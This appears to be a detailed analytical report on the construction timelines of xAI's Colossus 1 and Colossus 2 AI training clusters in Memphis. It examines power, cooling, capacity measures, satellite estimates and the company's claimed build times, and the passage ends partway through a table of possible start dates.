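# How fast xAI built its Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 training clusters

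## What has to be built, and how build speed is measured

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 in and around Memphis, Tennessee, to train and run its Grok language models. Each is a training cluster, a large number of GPUs (the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI) networked so that they can train one model together. The research group Epoch AI tracks large AI computing sites using satellite images and public records, and Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity of the 96 it covers. xAI says it brought the first part of Colossus 1 online in 122 days. The meaning of that figure depends on what work it includes and which events xAI used as the start and end of the count.

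Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and his rocket company SpaceX bought it on 2 February 2026. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, called the purchase an unconventional deal between two privately held firms. Gizmodo (2026) reported the renaming to SpaceXAI on 6 July, and in October the company became SpaceXSI, for SpaceX Super Intelligence. This report calls it xAI throughout. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and it gives its own account of both builds in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing in which false statements carry legal liability.

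### From a bare site to a training run

A cluster needs a building, electricity, cooling, racks of computers and a network to join them. Engineers then test the system before starting a training job.

Building the shell of a data center takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets, according to Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center*. A builder can skip most of that time with a retrofit, which fits out an existing building, whereas a greenfield project starts on empty land. xAI chose retrofits at both sites. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux building, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. SemiAnalysis' *xAI’s Colossus 2* reports that xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse for the second site in March 2025.

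Electricity usually takes longest. Electrical Contractor reports that developers in the United States now wait an average of four years from first requesting a grid connection to receiving the contracted megawatts, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. In that time the utility studies the load, plans transmission upgrades, buys equipment, builds lines and substations, and obtains approvals. On-site generation, mostly from gas turbines, avoids the wait for a grid connection, but turbines emit pollutants and so need air permits. These permits take months to years, depending on their type and the jurisdiction, according to *Navigating the Data Center Construction Boom* (2026), a guide by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

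Cooling is a large job because AI racks are so dense. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an Nvidia NVL72 rack packs 72 Blackwell GPUs into a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans alone cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which releases it outdoors through rows of chillers or cooling towers. Building Design+Construction's *What really drives data center construction* estimates that major electrical and mechanical components like these take 25 to 55 weeks to deliver, and says one missed delivery can delay commissioning (the testing and start-up of the systems) by six months.

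The racks and the network come next. Lockwood's technical note on Colossus 1 lists eight GPUs per server and, in the racks from one of its two suppliers, eight servers per rack. At that density, the first 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,560 racks. Each GPU has its own network adapter for traffic with other GPUs, and the adapters connect to a three-layer tree of switches. Technicians therefore had to make about 100,000 connections at the servers, in addition to those between switches.

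Much of this work can happen in parallel, because chips, chillers and turbines come from different suppliers and a builder can order them all before the building is ready. At Colossus 2, for example, some racks were already in place in July 2025, according to a Musk post cited by SemiAnalysis. According to the dated log in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, 121 chillers stood outside the building on 8 September, while several gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi were in position but not fully connected. By 19 October, the turbines looked connected.

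The last stretch is harder to shorten, because a rack needs both power and cooling to run, and a training job across the whole cluster needs a working network between the racks. Builders save time by working in stages. Construction SuperConference's *Power Strategies for Data Center Construction* describes crews who test systems and switch them on piece by piece as equipment and power arrive, and a lab can start training on the part that works. The full site still has to wait for the slowest of the work done in parallel, which at most sites is power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts typical lead times at one to two years, and at one to three for sites above a gigawatt, where several buildings go up in phases and some of the work can overlap.

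### Three meanings of a megawatt

Companies state the size of a cluster in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW), but they do not all measure the same thing. Epoch AI defines IT power as the power available to the GPU servers, network equipment and storage. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and everything else on the site. Epoch gives 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power for one stage of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The ratio of facility power to IT power, called power usage effectiveness (PUE), is 1.4 for that stage.

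SpaceX uses its own term, "compute power", which the glossary in its filing does not define, although the glossary does define PUE. The company reports about 210 MW of compute power for the first cluster at Colossus 2, which has about 110,000 Blackwell GB200 processors. Epoch AI takes the term to mean the power of the GPU servers alone and multiplies it by 1.14 to allow for network and storage, which gives 239 MW of IT power.

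Arithmetic supports part of that reading. If 210 MW were facility power, then at Epoch's usual overheads for a company like xAI, the servers would get about 86 kilowatts for every 72 GPUs, less than an NVL72 rack needs. If it were IT power, they would get about 120 kilowatts, which is plausible. So compute power could mean either server power or IT power, and the estimate changes by 14 percent depending on which is used.

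Suppose a site has 800 MW of IT power and a facility overhead of 25 percent. The owner can describe it in several ways, all of them accurate:

| Measure | What it counts | Size of the site |
|---|---|---|
| GPU server power | The AI servers alone | about 700 MW |
| IT power | Servers, network and storage | 800 MW |
| Facility power | IT power plus cooling, lighting and losses | 1,000 MW |
| Average draw | Electricity the site uses over time | 600–800 MW |

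The last row applies Epoch AI's finding that data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. For overhead, Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless evidence supports a different value. The site in the table has 960 MW at a ratio of 1.2, which is short of a gigawatt, and 1,120 MW at 1.4.

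The term "gigawatt-scale" is looser still. SpaceX defines it as infrastructure designed to generate, transmit or consume approximately one gigawatt or more, so a site can qualify on its design before the computers that will use the power have arrived. When Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 was running as the first gigawatt training cluster, Epoch put its IT power at 239 MW.

Megawatts are also a poor measure of computing capacity when chips differ in efficiency. Analysts therefore convert a mix of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs (the generation before Blackwell) with the same peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic. By Epoch's figures, the 110,000 processors in the first cluster at Colossus 2 equal about 278,000 H100s.

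### Where the clock starts and stops

There is no standard start or end point for measuring build time. It can be counted from when the company buys the site, clears land or installs the first rack. The end point can be first power, the first training job or full capacity. The word "operational" is also ambiguous. Epoch AI found that some companies use it for the day a site first draws power and others for the day the computers come online.

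How long Colossus 1 took to build depends heavily on the cluster size at which the build is counted as finished, and any of three sizes is a fair choice. Epoch AI dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared on the site. The cluster reached 25,000 H100-equivalents after 109 days, 100,000 after 131 days, and 200,000 after 299 days.

The choice of start event matters more at Colossus 2. Epoch counts from land clearing on 28 February 2025, and SemiAnalysis from the purchase of the site on 7 March. If the first cluster was ready on 19 October, the date of the satellite image Epoch relies on, the build took 233 or 226 days. Counting from the first racks in July would give between 80 and 110 days. SpaceX gives a figure of 91 days in the filing, which is within that range, but doesn't name a start event in that passage.

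SpaceX compares its figures with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW greenfield data center, and calls the comparison illustrative. The two aren't directly comparable, because the benchmark includes the 18 to 24 months it takes to build a new shell, and xAI started with an existing shell at both sites. But Epoch estimates that the first 100,000 GPUs of Colossus 1 needed about 139 MW of IT power, so xAI was fitting out a larger site than the benchmark's. A like-for-like comparison would measure the time from finished shell to running computers at both xAI's sites and the benchmark site.

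### How outsiders estimate capacity

Epoch's method starts from the fact that the cooling equipment of an AI data center is too large to hide. Analysts identify the type of cooling in satellite or aerial images and count the units and their fans. A statistical model, which Epoch fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, turns the number and diameter of the fans and the floor area of each unit into a cooling capacity. Epoch AI then calculates:

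IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The division is needed because the chillers also remove heat from power supplies and lights. In September 2025, Colossus 2 had 121 chillers, which could support about 200 MW, or 1.65 MW each. SemiAnalysis had counted 119 chillers on 22 August and also estimated roughly 200 MW.

Where Epoch knows how many chips a site holds, it estimates the site's power by multiplying that number by the server power per chip and by 1.14. It trusts this second method more, though the data are harder to get. Air permits also help because they list the capacities of backup generators or gas turbines, but they describe plans that may change.

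Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how fast the fans run. In practice the errors have been smaller. Epoch AI describes its estimates as near-perfect in the two cases where it knew the true capacity, and within a factor of 1.5 where it had some other reference point, such as a chip count. In one of the two cases with a known capacity, a Google building in Omaha, the model gave 210.5 MW and the water flow in a permit implies about 212 MW.

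The current *Methodology* gives a narrower range, with predictions between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values, and estimates an 80 percent chance that any IT power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. However, Epoch tuned the model on those same reference values, so its errors are probably somewhat larger at new sites. The analysts also have to identify the equipment correctly. When they mistook the condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

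Even the widest of these margins, a factor of two either way, is informative for Colossus 2. It turns the 239 MW figure into a range of about 120 to 480 MW.

Dates are less certain than capacities when Epoch has no direct sign that a building is running. It then assumes by default that operation starts 150 days after the roof is finished, which allows time for interior work, racks and network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch waits until there is evidence of both. A date that rests on this default cannot show that a company fitted out a building faster than usual, because the default is based on the usual pace. The rule is also of little use for a retrofit, where the roof is older than the project. The dates for both Colossus sites therefore depend on images of outdoor equipment and on what xAI has disclosed.

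Low-resolution images arrive about every three days, weather permitting, but images sharp enough to show individual fans are sporadic. In Epoch's log of Colossus 2, the estimate of IT power rises from 239 MW on 13 January 2026 to 490 MW in the next entry, on 6 April. The new capacity could have come online at any time in those 83 days.

This evidence is also not wholly independent of xAI. The 239 MW figure comes from the 210 MW in SpaceX's filing, with the chiller count as a check, and Epoch cites Musk's posts in support of the October date. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch does publish its method, though without detailed guidance on reading the images, while SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies.

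Satellite images also cannot show whether the GPUs at a site form one network. Epoch counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as a single data center if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them. SpaceX makes a stronger claim for Colossus 2, whose buildings are in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi. It calls them part of one "coherent" cluster, meaning that the GPUs can train a model together. Outsiders can confirm from the chillers and turbines that the power is there, but they depend on the company's word for the network and for the day the first training job began.

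## Colossus 1: from an empty factory to 200,000 GPUs

Before xAI had a site, it received quotes of 18 to 24 months for a new data center, Musk said in February 2025 during the livestream that launched the Grok 3 model. He took the quotes to mean that "losing is a certainty", according to NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals ‘why Memphis’ for xAI supercomputer*, and decided that xAI would have to do the job itself. It didn't have time to construct a building, so it looked for a vacant factory in good condition. It found one in southwest Memphis, where Electrolux had made appliances until June 2022.

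The plant was only about ten years old. Phoenix Investors (2023), the firm that became xAI's landlord, lists 785,000 square feet of floor on 217 acres, 61 loading docks, ceilings up to 40 feet high, air conditioning throughout, a cooling tower and heavy electrical feeds. The docks and high, open floor suited a project that had to bring in well over a thousand racks quickly. Musk said the factory provided "shelter for the computers". Its electrical supply was far too small for the cluster. *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI ‘Colossus’* (Buntz, 2025) puts the original supply at 15 MW, and Lockwood gives only 8 MW as late as July 2024, while the first 100,000 GPUs needed about 139 MW for the computers alone.

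### Who bought the factory, and when xAI arrived

xAI did not buy the building. An affiliate of Phoenix Investors, a Milwaukee firm that renovates old factories and leases them out, bought it from Electrolux in December 2023. Surrett (2023), in *Former Electrolux plant bought by Milwaukee group*, reported the sale in the Memphis press on 26 December, and Phoenix announced it the next day. The price was $35 million, according to CommercialSearch's *SpaceX Pays $185M for Memphis Data Center*, which cites the property database Yardi Matrix. The deal also included 580 acres of adjoining land.

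*The Factory That Changed Everything*, a post signed "Yair" in the newsletter Infrastructure Research, counts the build from that purchase. Yair writes that xAI had already been building for six months when the public heard of the project in June 2024. By that count, the build took about 250 days, roughly twice as long as xAI claims.

Phoenix's announcement is hard to reconcile with this. On 27 December the firm advertised the building as immediately available for lease and "ready for its next manufacturer", which a landlord has no reason to do when a tenant is already working inside. Yair also says the building was empty from 2020, two years before Electrolux stopped production. He adds that signs of the project in public records first appear in a colleague's dataset on 1 December 2023. Even if those signs did point to xAI, they would show early interest in the site rather than the start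 of construction.

Ritter and Kirk (2025), in *Former Electrolux facility to house one of the world's largest supercomputers*, report that Phoenix had leased the property to xAI by March 2024. Teslarati traces the site's certificate-of-occupancy permit to CTC Property LLC, an xAI affiliate whose incorporation in March fits that date. The first outside evidence of work at the site is a new road that Epoch AI dates to 24 April.

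xAI stayed a tenant for the whole of the build. SpaceX bought the property only in 2026, for $185 million, according to CoStar News' *Musk's rocket firm buys Memphis data center for AI projects* (2026). The same article has xAI occupying and operating the site from June 2024, which is too late for the start of work, since the road was there in April.

Few people in Memphis knew about the plan before it was announced. NPR (2024) found that the mayor, the chamber of commerce and the utilities knew, while city council members learned of it the night before the announcement or on the day. One of those members, Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, represents the district where the factory stands. The chamber's chief executive, Ted Townsend, announced the project on 5 June (Corder, 2024, *Musk’s xAI building world’s largest supercomputer in Memphis*).

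Counting from the announcement therefore misses the first weeks of work and makes xAI look faster than it was. Hetzner (2024) wrote in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* that xAI had selected the site only in June, and the article's headline gave a build time of three months.

xAI built Colossus 1 much faster than the public schedule. The business publication The Information reported in May 2024 that the supercomputer would be ready by August 2025. In mid-June, Daily Memphian's *The xAI gigafactory could be ready this summer or fall* (2024) quoted an unnamed source who expected it eight to twelve months sooner, between August and December 2024. xAI announced the first 100,000 GPUs near the early end of that range.

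### Fitting out the shell

The most detailed account of the interior is Kennedy (2024), *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*, a tour for the hardware site ServeTheHome. Supermicro, which made the racks shown, sponsored the tour, as Kennedy discloses at the start. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* adds that Musk and his team reviewed the footage in advance, had parts of it blurred, and allowed filming only in the Supermicro portion of the cluster. The tour explains the equipment well but is a poor source on what went wrong. But Kennedy visited twice, in August 2024 during construction and again to film when the first 100,000 GPUs were running.

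Supermicro and Dell each supplied about half of the racks, according to Lockwood. Fortune (2024) named both companies in June and reported a 19 June post in which Michael Dell said his firm was building an "AI factory" with Nvidia for Grok. The post came two weeks after the public announcement, so xAI's server suppliers were at work while it was still preparing the building.

xAI built the cluster out of one repeated unit, the rack. As Kennedy describes it, eight of Supermicro's 64-GPU racks with their networking form a group of 512 GPUs. The first cluster filled four halls of about 25,000 GPUs each. If the Dell racks hold the same number, a hall has about 49 such groups, and crews did essentially the same job almost 200 times.

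The cooling follows from the choice of building, and it works in stages:

1. Liquid runs through plates on the GPUs, on the ordinary processors and on the switch chips that connect them inside the server.
2. A unit at the bottom of the rack pumps this liquid around and passes its heat to the building's water. It has spare pumps and power supplies, so a technician can replace one without shutting down the rack.
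3. Fans still cool the smaller parts, such as memory and power supplies. They blow the warm air out through the back of the rack, where a door built like a car radiator takes up the heat.
4. Large pipes carry the warm water out of the building to chillers, which cool it and send it back.

The radiator doors matter most for speed. With them, a rack adds almost no heat to the room, and Kennedy says xAI wanted this to avoid installing massive air handlers. The hall then needs water, power and fiber, and the factory's own ventilation hardly matters. The doors also cool the storage, network and general-purpose servers, so xAI could use one system for both air-cooled equipment and liquid-cooled racks. Data Center Frontier describes the building as a container for standard racks.

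xAI rented the chillers outside. Musk's team said on the Grok 3 livestream that it had leased a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States, as Buntz reports, though that share is the company's own estimate. Renting avoided a long wait for new equipment. Major components usually take at least 25 weeks to arrive, so chillers ordered on the first day would not have arrived by the time xAI said it had finished, 122 days (between 17 and 18 weeks) later. xAI also rented generators and used Tesla batteries to smooth the cluster's swings in demand.

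Many supercomputers use InfiniBand, a specialized networking technology, but xAI used Ethernet, which most offices and data centers already run on. Each server has nine connections, one for each of its eight GPUs and one for its own processors, which use a separate network. Each connection carries 400 gigabits per second. The GPU network lets one server read and write another's memory directly. Crews cut every fiber cable to length, fitted connectors to the ends and labeled it.

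On ordinary Ethernet, heavy streams of data can collide on one link while other links sit idle. This slows training because GPUs have to exchange results before they can continue, and all of them wait for the slowest transfer. Nvidia, which sold xAI the network, says its congestion control kept data throughput at 95 percent, with no packets lost to such collisions.

Lockwood repeats a rumor that xAI had not designed the four halls to run as a single system. If so, the first cluster was really four clusters of 25,000 GPUs. Later evidence suggests otherwise, since Epoch AI says that by February 2025 xAI had reported jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs, more than one hall of that size could hold. However, that figure is the company's own and describes the site after the expansion.

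There is less evidence about the crews. Kennedy attributes the pace to "a surge of experts" from different companies working side by side, and writes that he would have underestimated their number if he had only seen the finished halls. He gives no headcount and does not describe the shifts. Musk recalled tracking down a firmware mismatch at 4:20 in the morning, so at least some work went on overnight, but this does not show that construction ran around the clock.

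Kennedy saw work going on in parallel when he visited in August. Teams were moving huge power cables into place, and the lights on the radiator doors were changing color as racks came online. Conventionally, the electrical work would be finished before the computers started up.

### Testing the 122 days

Musk gave the figure in a post on 2 September 2024, writing that xAI had brought its cluster of 100,000 H100s online over the weekend and that "from start to finish, it was done in 122 days". Counting back from the day of the post gives a start date of 3 May, while counting back from the weekend gives 1 or 2 May. The timeline in xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* also begins in May 2024, with a "groundbreak".

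The start therefore falls about a month before the public announcement and at least a month after the lease. Other starting points give quite different build times:

| Start event | Date | Days to 2 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix announces its purchase | 27 December 2023 | 250 |
| xAI has the lease | by March 2024 | at least 155 |
| New road on the site | 24 April 2024 | 131 |
| xAI's implied start | 3 May 2024 | 122 |
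| Public announcement | 5 June 2024 | 89 |

The lease is a fair starting point for measuring how long a lab needs to go from securing a building to using it, and by that measure Colossus 1 took five months or more. The purchase is the wrong starting point because it was another company's investment, made without a tenant. Satellite evidence suggests that the construction itself took at least nine days longer than xAI says. The difference could depend on whether a new access road counts as part of the build. xAI has not explained what it counts as groundbreaking on a site where the building already stood.

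The end date is harder to check. Epoch AI also has the cluster reaching 100,000 H100-equivalents on 2 September, but that is the day of Musk's post, and Epoch uses company disclosures in its timeline, so its date isn't independent confirmation. Nvidia repeated the number in October 2024 and SpaceX did in 2026, but this adds little support because Nvidia supplied the chips and the network, and SpaceX owned xAI.

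SpaceX describes the project more carefully than most, saying that xAI reused the shell of an existing factory. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), the SemiAnalysis team that tracks the site, write that xAI erected the cluster "from scratch" in 122 days. That error matters for comparisons, because xAI did not have to put up a building.

This first cluster is usually said to have about 100,000 H100s. SpaceX gives its compute power as about 130 MW. Epoch gives 139 MW of IT power, which implies about 122 MW for the GPU servers alone after subtracting its allowance for network and storage. SpaceX's figure falls between the two, so it is unclear from Colossus 1 whether the company uses "compute power" to mean all IT power or only the power for GPU servers.

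### What was running in July and what in September

The separate 19-day figure covers a much smaller piece of work. Nvidia defines it as the period "from the time the first rack rolled onto the floor until training began". Some headlines turned this into 100,000 GPUs set up in 19 days, but Nvidia does not say how many GPUs that first training run used. Installing all 100,000 in 19 days would have meant more than 80 racks a day.

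xAI began training in Memphis in July 2024. The first rack must then have arrived between 12 June and 12 July, which leaves 40 to 70 days from xAI's implied start for getting the building ready. After training began, xAI needed another 33 to 63 days to reach the point that Musk announced in September. So the 19 days sit in the middle of the 122, and most of the GPUs probably started up after them.

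The power supply also suggests that the training that began in July most likely used only a small part of the cluster. By Epoch's figures, each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and storage. Even with nothing set aside for cooling, the 8 MW that Lockwood reports for July would run fewer than 6,000 GPUs, and the 15 MW in Musk's account would run about 11,000. Running any more depended on the rented generators.

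According to Epoch AI, 25,000 H100-equivalents were running by 11 August. One hall holds that many, so xAI may have brought the halls online one at a time. The other 75,000 would then have come online in the 22 days before Musk's post, at about 3,400 a day, compared with an average of 1,200 to 1,900 a day over the whole period from the first rack. The faster pace is possible if most of the racks were already in the halls and only needed power and water. Alternatively, Musk's 100,000 may have included GPUs that were in place but not yet working together.

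Getting the GPUs to work together took substantial work that a count of installed GPUs doesn't measure. On the Grok 3 livestream, which Buntz summarizes, xAI's engineers described servers with mismatched firmware, tangled network cabling and cosmic rays that flipped single bits in memory. Jimmy Ba, one of the engineers, called it "a battle against entropy" and warned that one flipped transistor could upset a training run on 100,000 GPUs. The team rerouted traffic and unplugged cables to see whether the system became more stable.

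On his second visit, Kennedy found all four halls running, with about 100,000 GPUs. He could not open a server because the machines were busy with training jobs. Supermicro's edition of his article is from December 2024, so if Musk's September announcement of the full 100,000 was premature, it was early by three months at most, and probably by much less.

### Did xAI double the cluster in 92 days?

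In the same September post, Musk said that Colossus would double to 200,000 GPUs "in a few months". Epoch AI counts 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s after the expansion. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory. Hetzner calls it roughly twice as powerful, but Epoch counts the 200,000 GPUs as 200,000 H100-equivalents, which treats the two chips as equal in arithmetic speed.

xAI says on its page that it built the cluster in 122 days and "then doubled it in 92 days". The same page has a timeline of 276 days from groundbreaking in May 2024 to "full scale" in February 2025. These figures do not add up:

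122 + 92 = 214 days

276 − 214 = 62 days unaccounted for

If the doubling had started as soon as the first cluster was online, it would have ended around 3 December 2024, but in xAI's own timeline it ended two months later. Overlap between the phases can't explain the difference, because it would make the total shorter than 214 days. Either there was a gap between the phases, or the 92 days and the 276 days end at different events.

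xAI kept working through September and October 2024. Nvidia wrote in October that xAI was doubling the system, and Kennedy saw the expansion moving quickly when he came to film. The dates would still fit a gap between the 122 days and the 92 days. There are 122 days from 1 May to 31 August, another 62 to 1 November, and 92 more to 1 February 2025, for a total of 276. If the 92 days began in November, the count must have started at a later step, such as the arrival of the first new racks, and left out the preparation before it.

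Alternatively, xAI may have installed the second 100,000 GPUs by early December and needed until February to get the enlarged cluster working at full scale. Townsend, the head of the Memphis chamber, did describe a doubling of Colossus's processing capability in early December. But according to a Reuters report on the chamber's 4 December statement, preserved in Slashdot's *Elon Musk's xAI Plans Massive Expansion of AI Supercomputer in Memphis*, Colossus "currently has 100,000 GPUs". The reporter may have used an old number, but the figure fits poorly with a doubling completed the day before.

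xAI's page is not a careful enough record to decide between these. It gives the size of the cluster as 200,000 H100s in one place and 180,000 in another, and it calls all of them H100s although a quarter were H200s. Nor does the 276-day figure identify a particular day, since the count from any date in May to the same date the following February comes to 276.

By xAI's own timeline, it took 154 days (276 minus 122) to get from one working cluster to the next. Epoch AI dates the 200,000 GPUs to 17 February 2025, when xAI reported jobs running on more than 150,000 of them, which makes the interval 168 days. Both intervals are well above 92 days.

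The difference matters for judging whether xAI got faster with practice. By the company's count, the second 100,000 GPUs took 30 days less than the first, as one would expect of a team that already had the building, the rack design and the suppliers. Measured from one working cluster to the next, the second 100,000 took 32 days longer than the first on xAI's timeline and 37 days longer on Epoch's. This doesn't prove that xAI got slower, because its crews may have been ready but waiting for chips or power, but it does make the 92-day figure weak evidence that xAI got faster.

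### Another 30,000 GPUs, and new cooling

xAI added one more block of chips to the building. Epoch AI records about 30,000 Blackwell GPUs, in Nvidia's GB200 configuration, by 22 July 2025. They raised the site's IT power from 278 to 340 MW and its capacity from 200,000 to 276,000 H100-equivalents. Each new GPU therefore counts for about two and a half H100s while drawing about one and a half times the power. This is why a small addition in chips was a large one in computing: the number of GPUs rose by 15 percent and capacity by 38 percent.

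xAI also had to redo some of what it had built in a hurry. By 17 September 2025 it had taken out some of the air-cooled chillers and was adding large cooling towers. By 11 February 2026 it had disconnected or removed all of the old chillers. Epoch AI does not say whether these were the rented units of 2024, but the effect is the same: the equipment that cooled the cluster at the start lasted less than a year and a half before xAI replaced it.

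The change may also have reduced computing time. Epoch lowered its estimate of the running IT power from 340 to 268 MW in September, and raised it again in November, when it expected a third substation to be supplying the building. One day before the lower estimate, Ontiveros and colleagues described the site as fully operational at about 300 MW, with roughly 200,000 of the older GPUs and 30,000 GB200s. The two accounts agree on what xAI had installed but differ on how much of it was running that month. When Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site in May 2026, it gave similar capacity figures of more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs.

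## Colossus 2: from a warehouse to the first 110,000 GPUs

Contractors were clearing land for a second site eleven days after the date Epoch AI gives for Colossus 1 reaching 200,000 GPUs. In December 2024 xAI had announced plans for at least a million GPUs in the Memphis area, but the 300 MW of grid power it had requested at the Electrolux factory would run not many more than the 200,000 already there.

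### Buying the warehouse

xAI chose an empty warehouse of about a million square feet at 5420 Tulane Road, in the Whitehaven district of Memphis, close to the Mississippi state line. Hardiman, in *Colossus*, a feature for The Daily Memphian, writes that the company had been focused on the building for months. He describes contractors felling rows of thin pines in front of it in late February, before the public knew what it was for. Epoch AI sees the land clearing in satellite images from 28 February. A reporter's account and the images agree, so the start of work is better documented here than at Colossus 1.

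The Greater Memphis Chamber announced the purchase on Friday 7 March, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's xAI buys new property in Memphis amid supercomputer expansion* (2025). Property records found by the local television station WREG show that CTC Properties, an xAI affiliate, bought the parcels that day for almost $80 million. According to SemiAnalysis, xAI also acquired two adjacent sites totaling 100 acres.

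Tree felling therefore began at least a week before xAI owned the land. Bisnow's *Elon Musk's xAI Pays $80M For Memphis Data Center Site* reported after the sale that work could begin "as soon as this week", so the public schedule lagged behind the actual work, as it had at Colossus 1.

Executives said they chose the site because it is near a 781 MW gas plant owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal company that supplies Memphis with electricity. They expected the plant to provide at least part of the power. xAI had asked the city utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), to study a 260 MW connection, and said the site could eventually hold 350,000 GPUs.

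Little of that had happened by 5 May, when MLGW (2025) reported that the Tulane Road site was not using significant amounts of electricity, gas or water. xAI had discussed connections of 260 MW to 1.1 GW but had not submitted a final request, so the utility had not begun the impact study it requires for any load of 5 MW or more. Work on the site may have continued, since construction needs little electricity, but a large cluster could not have been running on grid power that spring. At Epoch's figure of about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, including network and storage, 5 MW would run only about 2,300 GPUs, even with nothing set aside for cooling.

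### Racks, chillers and turbines

On 22 July, 137 days after the purchase, Musk posted two photographs from inside the building, which were the first sign of computers there. One was taken inside a cabinet and the other showed overhead cabling for GB200 servers, according to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Check Out the Neatly Dressed Cabling Inside Colossus 2*. Crews had installed and wired at least some racks by then, but the photographs don't show how many.

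None of those racks was part of a working cluster yet. In another post that day, which LatestLY reproduces, Musk wrote that the first batch of a planned 550,000 GPUs would "start going online in a few weeks". After a company representative held a call with local journalists, Hardiman reported in *XAI's second data center to come online within weeks* that xAI put the facility at 110,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX gave the same number for the first cluster in its filing the following year, so the plan for this stage seems not to have changed.

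A month later, the cooling was in place. SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers in an image from 22 August, 168 days after the purchase, and estimated their capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 GB200 GPUs. Epoch counted 121 on 8 September. xAI may have added two chillers in those 17 days, or the two groups may have differed slightly on what counts as a chiller. Either way, xAI had nearly stopped adding them, which suggests it had as much cooling as it wanted for the first cluster.

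The 200 MW of cooling is a little less than Epoch's figure of 239 MW of IT power for the first cluster, though, and would cover about 92,000 of the 110,000 GPUs. The gap is well within the error of an estimate based on fans and floor area. xAI may also have added a few chillers by October, since Epoch's next high-resolution image, from January, shows more of them.

SemiAnalysis headlined this part of its article "from zero to 200MW in six months", based on its count of cooling equipment, and compared that with 15 months for a rival site. Six months is a fair figure for installing the cooling, but it leaves out the time needed to get the GPUs running. SemiAnalysis noted in the same article that GPUs start working some time after the data center is ready, and it expected xAI to be training large models on the full cluster early in 2026. Other outlets then stretched the claim. Bisnow's *Musk's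 xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that the site had 200 MW of capacity "up and running".

Electricity seems to have come last. xAI had bought an old power plant across the state line, and on 8 September Epoch judged that several of the gas turbines there were not fully connected. Eight days later, SemiAnalysis described seven turbines as in operation. Both could be right if xAI connected the turbines that week, but it is also easy to misjudge from above whether a turbine is running.

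By 19 October the turbines looked connected, the batteries near the warehouse looked complete, and little construction remained around the turbines. Epoch matches this state of the site to the first cluster in SpaceX's filing. Its previous detailed image was 41 days older, so the cluster could have been ready on any day in between, which is 185 to 226 days after the purchase.

Press reports do little to narrow this down. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly will spend $18B+ more on Nvidia chips* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, still described Colossus 2 as under construction on 6 October. That would have been true whether or not the first cluster was running, because xAI was already extending the site.

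### What the 91 days can cover

SpaceX gives a much shorter time in its share prospectus. After giving the 122 days for Colossus 1, it writes that xAI brought the first cluster at Colossus 2, with 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of compute power, online "even faster in 91 days". The figure appears in the detailed passage on the clusters that Epoch cites and again in a shorter summary of the AI business. SpaceX doesn't say in either place what event started the count or what it means by "online". It mentions that Colossus 1 reused the shell of a factory, but not that Colossus 2 also started with an existing building.

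SpaceX is clearer about the megawatts, although it defines them under another name, nameplate compute draw. This is the number of installed GPUs multiplied by the "all-in power draw" of each. It excludes cooling, distribution losses and lighting, and SpaceX notes that it reflects installed capacity, not actual consumption. SpaceX uses both "nameplate compute draw" and "compute power" for the same total of about 1.0 GW for both Colossus sites, so the two terms probably mean the same thing. If so, the 210 MW reflects the GPUs xAI had installed, whether or not they were running.

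The processor count is also ambiguous, because Nvidia uses the name GB200 for a module that contains two GPUs. If SpaceX meant 110,000 modules, the cluster would have 220,000 GPUs and each 72-GPU rack would get about 69 kilowatts, far less than the 100 kilowatts or more that such a rack draws. With 110,000 GPUs, each rack would get about 137 kilowatts. Epoch AI has found that industry sources usually count individual GPUs when they give a number of GB200s, so it interprets the filing as meaning 110,000 GPUs.

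The 91 days cannot have begun with the purchase. Counted from 7 March, they would have ended on 6 June, and on 22 July Musk was still writing that the first GPUs would start going online in a few weeks. His post alone means that the count began in late April at the earliest, more than six weeks after xAI bought the building. The outside evidence points to a later start:

| Possible date for the first cluster | Evidence for that date | Start of a 91-day count | Days after purchase |
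|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | 119 chillers on site | 23 May | 77 |
| 8 September 2025 | 121 chillers, turbines not fully connected | 9 June | 94 |
| 19 October 2025 | Batteries and turbines look complete | 20 July | 135 |

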